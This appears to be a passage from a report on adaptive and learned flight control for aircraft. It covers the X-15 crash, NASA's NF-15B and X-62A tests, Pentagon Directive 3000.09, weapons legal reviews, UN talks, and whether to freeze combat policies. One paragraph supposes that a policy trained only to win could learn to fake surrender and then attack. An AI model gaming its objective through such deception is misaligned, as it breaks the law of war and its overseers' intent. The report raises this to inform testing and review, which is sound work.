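On November 15, 1967, Major Michael Adams lost control of this aircraft at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound, according to *The X-15 3-65 Accident*. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* traces the start of the trouble to an electrical fault in an onboard experiment, not to the adaptive system. The fault disturbed the guidance and control systems. Adams reported that the controls felt "squirrelly" and, 22 seconds later, that he was in a spin.

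After three turns, the aircraft came out of the spin into a 45-degree upside-down dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation. The gains should have fallen as the air thickened, but the oscillation kept the system from reducing them enough. The tail surfaces were already moving back and forth as fast as they could, so they had little movement left for a recovery. The aircraft broke up and Adams died.

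In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced this behavior with a detailed model of the aircraft and the MH-96. They then used later theory to design an adaptive controller that they could prove correct. Their proof, like those in the earlier section on testing, applies to the equations, and an electrical fault may break the assumptions behind them.

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* calls this the only accident to have killed crew on an aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. That is weak evidence of safety, because few such vehicles have carried people. The aircraft's own record was also too short to establish much. Even if all 64 of its earlier flights had gone perfectly, the 3/*n* rule would only have put its failure rate below 4.7%. NASA's later Space Launch System rocket has an adaptive controller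 that borrows from the X-15's.

### A neural network on an F-15

In 2006 NASA engineers let a neural network learn in flight on the NF-15B, a heavily modified F-15. The network recorded how the aircraft responded and used this to adjust the gains of a conventional control law. Like the MH-96, it tuned the controller and didn't choose maneuvers.

In an invented example, a pilot asks for a pitch acceleration of 10 degrees per second squared. The control law is based on an estimate that each degree of tail movement provides 2, so it commands 5 degrees. But damage has halved the effect to 1 per degree. If the controller moves its estimate halfway to the latest measurement at each update, the estimate falls from 2 to 1.5, then 1.25, then 1.125. The command grows from 5 degrees to 6.7, 8 and 8.9, approaching the 10 degrees that the damaged aircraft needs.

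The same rule adjusts the controller even when the measurements are misleading. If a gust pitches the nose up just as the tail moves, the controller overestimates the tail's effect and makes its next correction too weak.

In *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes describe tests that simulated one of the two horizontal tail surfaces sticking in place. Pilots flew in formation with another aircraft, with and without adaptation. The network generally improved the response in pitch, but pilots tended to overcorrect in roll, so the aircraft rocked from side to side.

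Bosworth reports in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* that the aircraft also flew with a sudden simulated loss of pitch stability. Adaptation increased the stability margin, but the network kept changing as the pilot maneuvered. That complicates approval, because results from a test one minute into the flight don't apply to the controller at five minutes. Burken, Hanson and colleagues later compared several improved designs on the same type of aircraft in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*.

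### "Learn-on-the-fly" control on the X-62A

Lockheed Martin has since flown an adaptive system called SAFE (Smart Adaptive Flight Control Environment) on the X-62A. It adds corrections to an aircraft's existing control laws in real time, so engineers don't have to wait for the jet to land to fix a handling fault. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Demos Revolutionary Adaptive Flight Control* describes a "learn-on-the-fly" capability but assigns "online learning" to the next version of the system. The version flown so far therefore seems closer to tuning than to learning a policy. The company gives no measurements of how well the system worked or how far it could alter the controls.

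According to their developers, the agents that flew the X-62A in 2025 and 2026, including those in HAVE REMY, learned before takeoff rather than in flight.

### A robot that searches its own archive

The best-known example of selection comes from a six-legged walking robot. Cully, Clune and colleagues describe it in *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), published in *Nature* the following year. Before any damage occurred, they used MAP-Elites in simulation to build an archive of about 13,000 gaits. They sorted the gaits by the fraction of time each leg touched the ground, so the archive included many that hardly used one leg or another.

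A damaged robot adapts without diagnosing the fault. It picks the gait with the most promising predicted speed, tries it for a few seconds and measures the result. It corrects its prediction for that gait and, to a lesser degree, for similar ones. It repeats this until the measured speed of a gait it has tried exceeds 90% of the best predicted speed left in the archive.

Suppose gaits A and B both rely on the left front leg and have predicted speeds of 0.30 and 0.29 meters per second, while gait C spares that leg and has a predicted speed of 0.25. After the leg breaks, the robot tries A and reaches only 0.05, so it lowers its predictions to 0.05 for A and, say, 0.08 for B. C now has the highest prediction, so the robot tries it next, without testing B. It reaches 0.23 and stops, because 0.23 is more than 90% of 0.25.

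The real robot usually found a working gait in under two minutes, even with a leg missing. The same procedure also found faster gaits for an undamaged robot, at about 0.32 meters per second compared with 0.24 for a standard gait that people had designed.

Nobody programmed these gaits or specified which one the robot should use for each type of damage. But every gait was in the archive before the damage occurred, so engineers could have inspected each one in advance. They still could not have tested every gait under every possible type of damage.

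The method carries over poorly to aircraft. A robot that picks a bad gait only stumbles, but a damaged aircraft descending at 50 meters per second would lose 250 meters in a failed five-second trial, and 2,500 meters in ten. An aircraft would need either plenty of height or a monitor that rejects dangerous trials, and the monitor's own model may be wrong after the damage.

### Why learning a whole policy in flight is impractical

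None of these systems learned a new policy in the air, in large part because reinforcement learning needs so much experience. At ten commands a second, a five-minute engagement provides 3,000 decisions. Heron Systems' Falco trained in simulation for the equivalent of about 12 years of flying, or nearly four billion decisions at that rate. Even the modest Brazilian experiment with two pairs of F-16s used 500,000 steps of about five seconds each, or roughly 29 days of flying.

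Exploration is another obstacle. Run-time assurance can block the most dangerous attempts in flight, but the aircraft could still lose a fight while it experiments. It could in principle learn from onboard simulations instead, but its new policy would then depend on a simulator that it had corrected from a few minutes of data.

### What the Pentagon requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Its 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The directive exempts unarmed aircraft. Under its definition, an armed aircraft is "semi-autonomous" if its learned controller only does the flying and an operator chooses each target, so a new maneuver doesn't by itself change how the Pentagon classifies the aircraft.

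Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this review, nor do certain operator-supervised systems that defend bases or vehicles. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

The testing rules apply to both categories. Testers must show that a system works as expected against opponents who adapt, and their work must include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior." That phrase covers much of what a search produces. The directive doesn't specify how to do this analysis or how much is enough.

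Changes bring further duties:

- After the first round of operational testing, any change to the system needs testing to confirm that it hasn't weakened critical safety features.
- The testers must identify any new "operating states", and each new or revised state may need tests of its own. A change in how the system moves between states may mean testing the whole system again.
- If the algorithms, missions, targets, environment or expected countermeasures differ so much that they fall outside the earlier approval, the senior officials have to review an autonomous weapon again.

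The second of these rules suits scripted controllers better than learned ones. When an engineer adds a situation to BUD FSM, everyone can see the new state. Retraining a neural network can change its response in every situation without adding an identifiable state, so testers have to judge how much has changed.

The directive does not forbid a weapon from learning in service. But if a policy updates itself in flight, nobody can test the change before it takes effect. An onboard computer that could simulate a five-minute flight in three seconds would need more than eight hours to run 10,000 simulated tests of a single update. The directive favors having people retrain the system between missions. Before a weapon enters service, the officials must verify that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behavior.

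### A directive under revision

These requirements may already have changed. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. It calls for adopting AI faster and removing unnecessary barriers to its use, but also for AI to be reliable and controllable.

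In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected to the short deadline. He questioned whether anyone had properly analyzed the risks to US troops, and warned that adversaries might provoke incidents by manipulating systems the military had fielded hastily.

Some in Congress want to put the review process into law, where the Pentagon could not revise it alone. The Senate Armed Services Committee included this in its draft of the 2027 defense bill, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported. The draft would also create a central record of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. This record could help people testing learned controllers, because a failure in one aircraft gives them a starting point for finding related failures in others. The same article reported that the Pentagon's budget request would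 cut its operational testing office by two-thirds.

The directive's central requirement is that people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase with no formal definition. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that a weapon's category can depend on how the military uses it. For example, a drone that can complete an attack alone may still wait for an operator's decision because its procedures require one.

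### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" in some or all circumstances. The article doesn't prescribe how to conduct this review, and states don't have to publish the results. The United States hasn't joined the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews when the Pentagon acquires or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

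A tactic may raise a legal question, though a tighter turn or an unusual climb rarely does. Suppose the simulated opponents in a training program stop attacking any aircraft that appears to surrender. A policy trained only to win could learn to fake surrender and then attack, and the protocol forbids killing an enemy by that kind of deception. Lawyers would miss this if they examined the aircraft and its weapons but not how the policy behaved.

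A legal review also describes a weapon only as it was when reviewed. If retraining changes how the system selects targets, the facts behind the lawyers' conclusion may no longer hold. In *Winning by the Rules*, an article on improving weapons reviews, Wood and Hamilton (2026) treat it as well known that battlefield technology changes faster than militaries do. A policy that learned in service would make the problem worse, since each aircraft might need its own review.

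### The UN decision of November 2026

Governments have discussed specific rules for autonomous weapons since 2013. On November 21, 2026, after five days of talks in Geneva, 128 states agreed to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Nearly 100 countries had wanted to negotiate a legally binding one.

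The agreement does not settle whether the rules will be binding. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributed the weaker wording to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) emphasized the lack of a firm commitment. States have also long disagreed about what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. If they settle on a definition based on selecting and attacking targets, as the Pentagon has, the rules will barely cover how a learned policy flies the aircraft.

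### Civil aviation and frozen models

In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning for systems that assist people or work alongside them. The guidance covers models that finish learning before approval and then stay frozen, but excludes those that keep learning in operation. It also left reinforcement learning for a later edition, so it didn't yet offer a route to approval for most of the policies described earlier in this report. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI in aviation.

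The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for developing and certifying aviation products that contain machine learning. It was still a draft in 2025, and its first edition concentrates on models that learn before release, from examples with known answers. The US Federal Aviation Administration similarly distinguished in its 2024 roadmap between "learned" AI, which is static, and "learning" AI, which keeps changing.

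None of this permanently bans learning in service, but a manufacturer that wanted to certify such a system would have no agreed method to follow. Airlines can manage with frozen models more easily than air forces can, because air forces face opponents who can study a controller and look for its weaknesses.

### Whether to freeze a combat policy

Freezing a policy ensures that aircraft fly the same one engineers tested. It also keeps the policy the same across a fleet. If 100 aircraft each learned from their own flights, engineers would soon have 100 different policies, and testing each one with 10,000 flights would take a million flights. Freezing also helps investigators after an accident, because they can rerun the policy with the recorded inputs without having to reconstruct what its weights were at the time.

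The drawback of a policy that doesn't change is that an opponent can study it. Banger needed only five fights against Falco to find a way through the early passes. An opponent with a copy of the policy could do far more by training a new policy solely to beat it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes such an attack in the game of Go. The attacking program won more than 97% of its games against a frozen copy of KataGo, which plays better than any human, even though the attacker played ordinary Go badly. Air combat differs from Go in many ways, but the result shows that a frozen policy can be very strong against normal opponents and still be vulnerable to one that has trained against it.

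A frozen policy can still be unpredictable if it chooses some actions at random. If it breaks left or right with equal probability, even an opponent who has read every weight in the network will predict the direction correctly only half the time. Randomizing works only where several actions are about equally good, and it doesn't fix a weakness that they all share.

Learning in flight has limits too, because an opponent can influence what the policy learns. An opponent who breaks left in several harmless encounters may teach the policy to expect it, and then break right in a real fight. Retraining on the ground doesn't remove every weakness either. After KataGo's developers trained it against the known attack, researchers found new attacks that worked.

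Retraining between missions is nevertheless the most practical compromise at present. The X-62A team worked this way during the dogfight tests. An air force could also carry several tested policies and vary which one it uses, so that an opponent who has studied one may meet another. However, testing limits how quickly engineers can fix a weakness. If a corrected policy needs two weeks of tests, the aircraft must meanwhile fly with a known fault, stay on the ground, or use the new policy before it has been fully checked.
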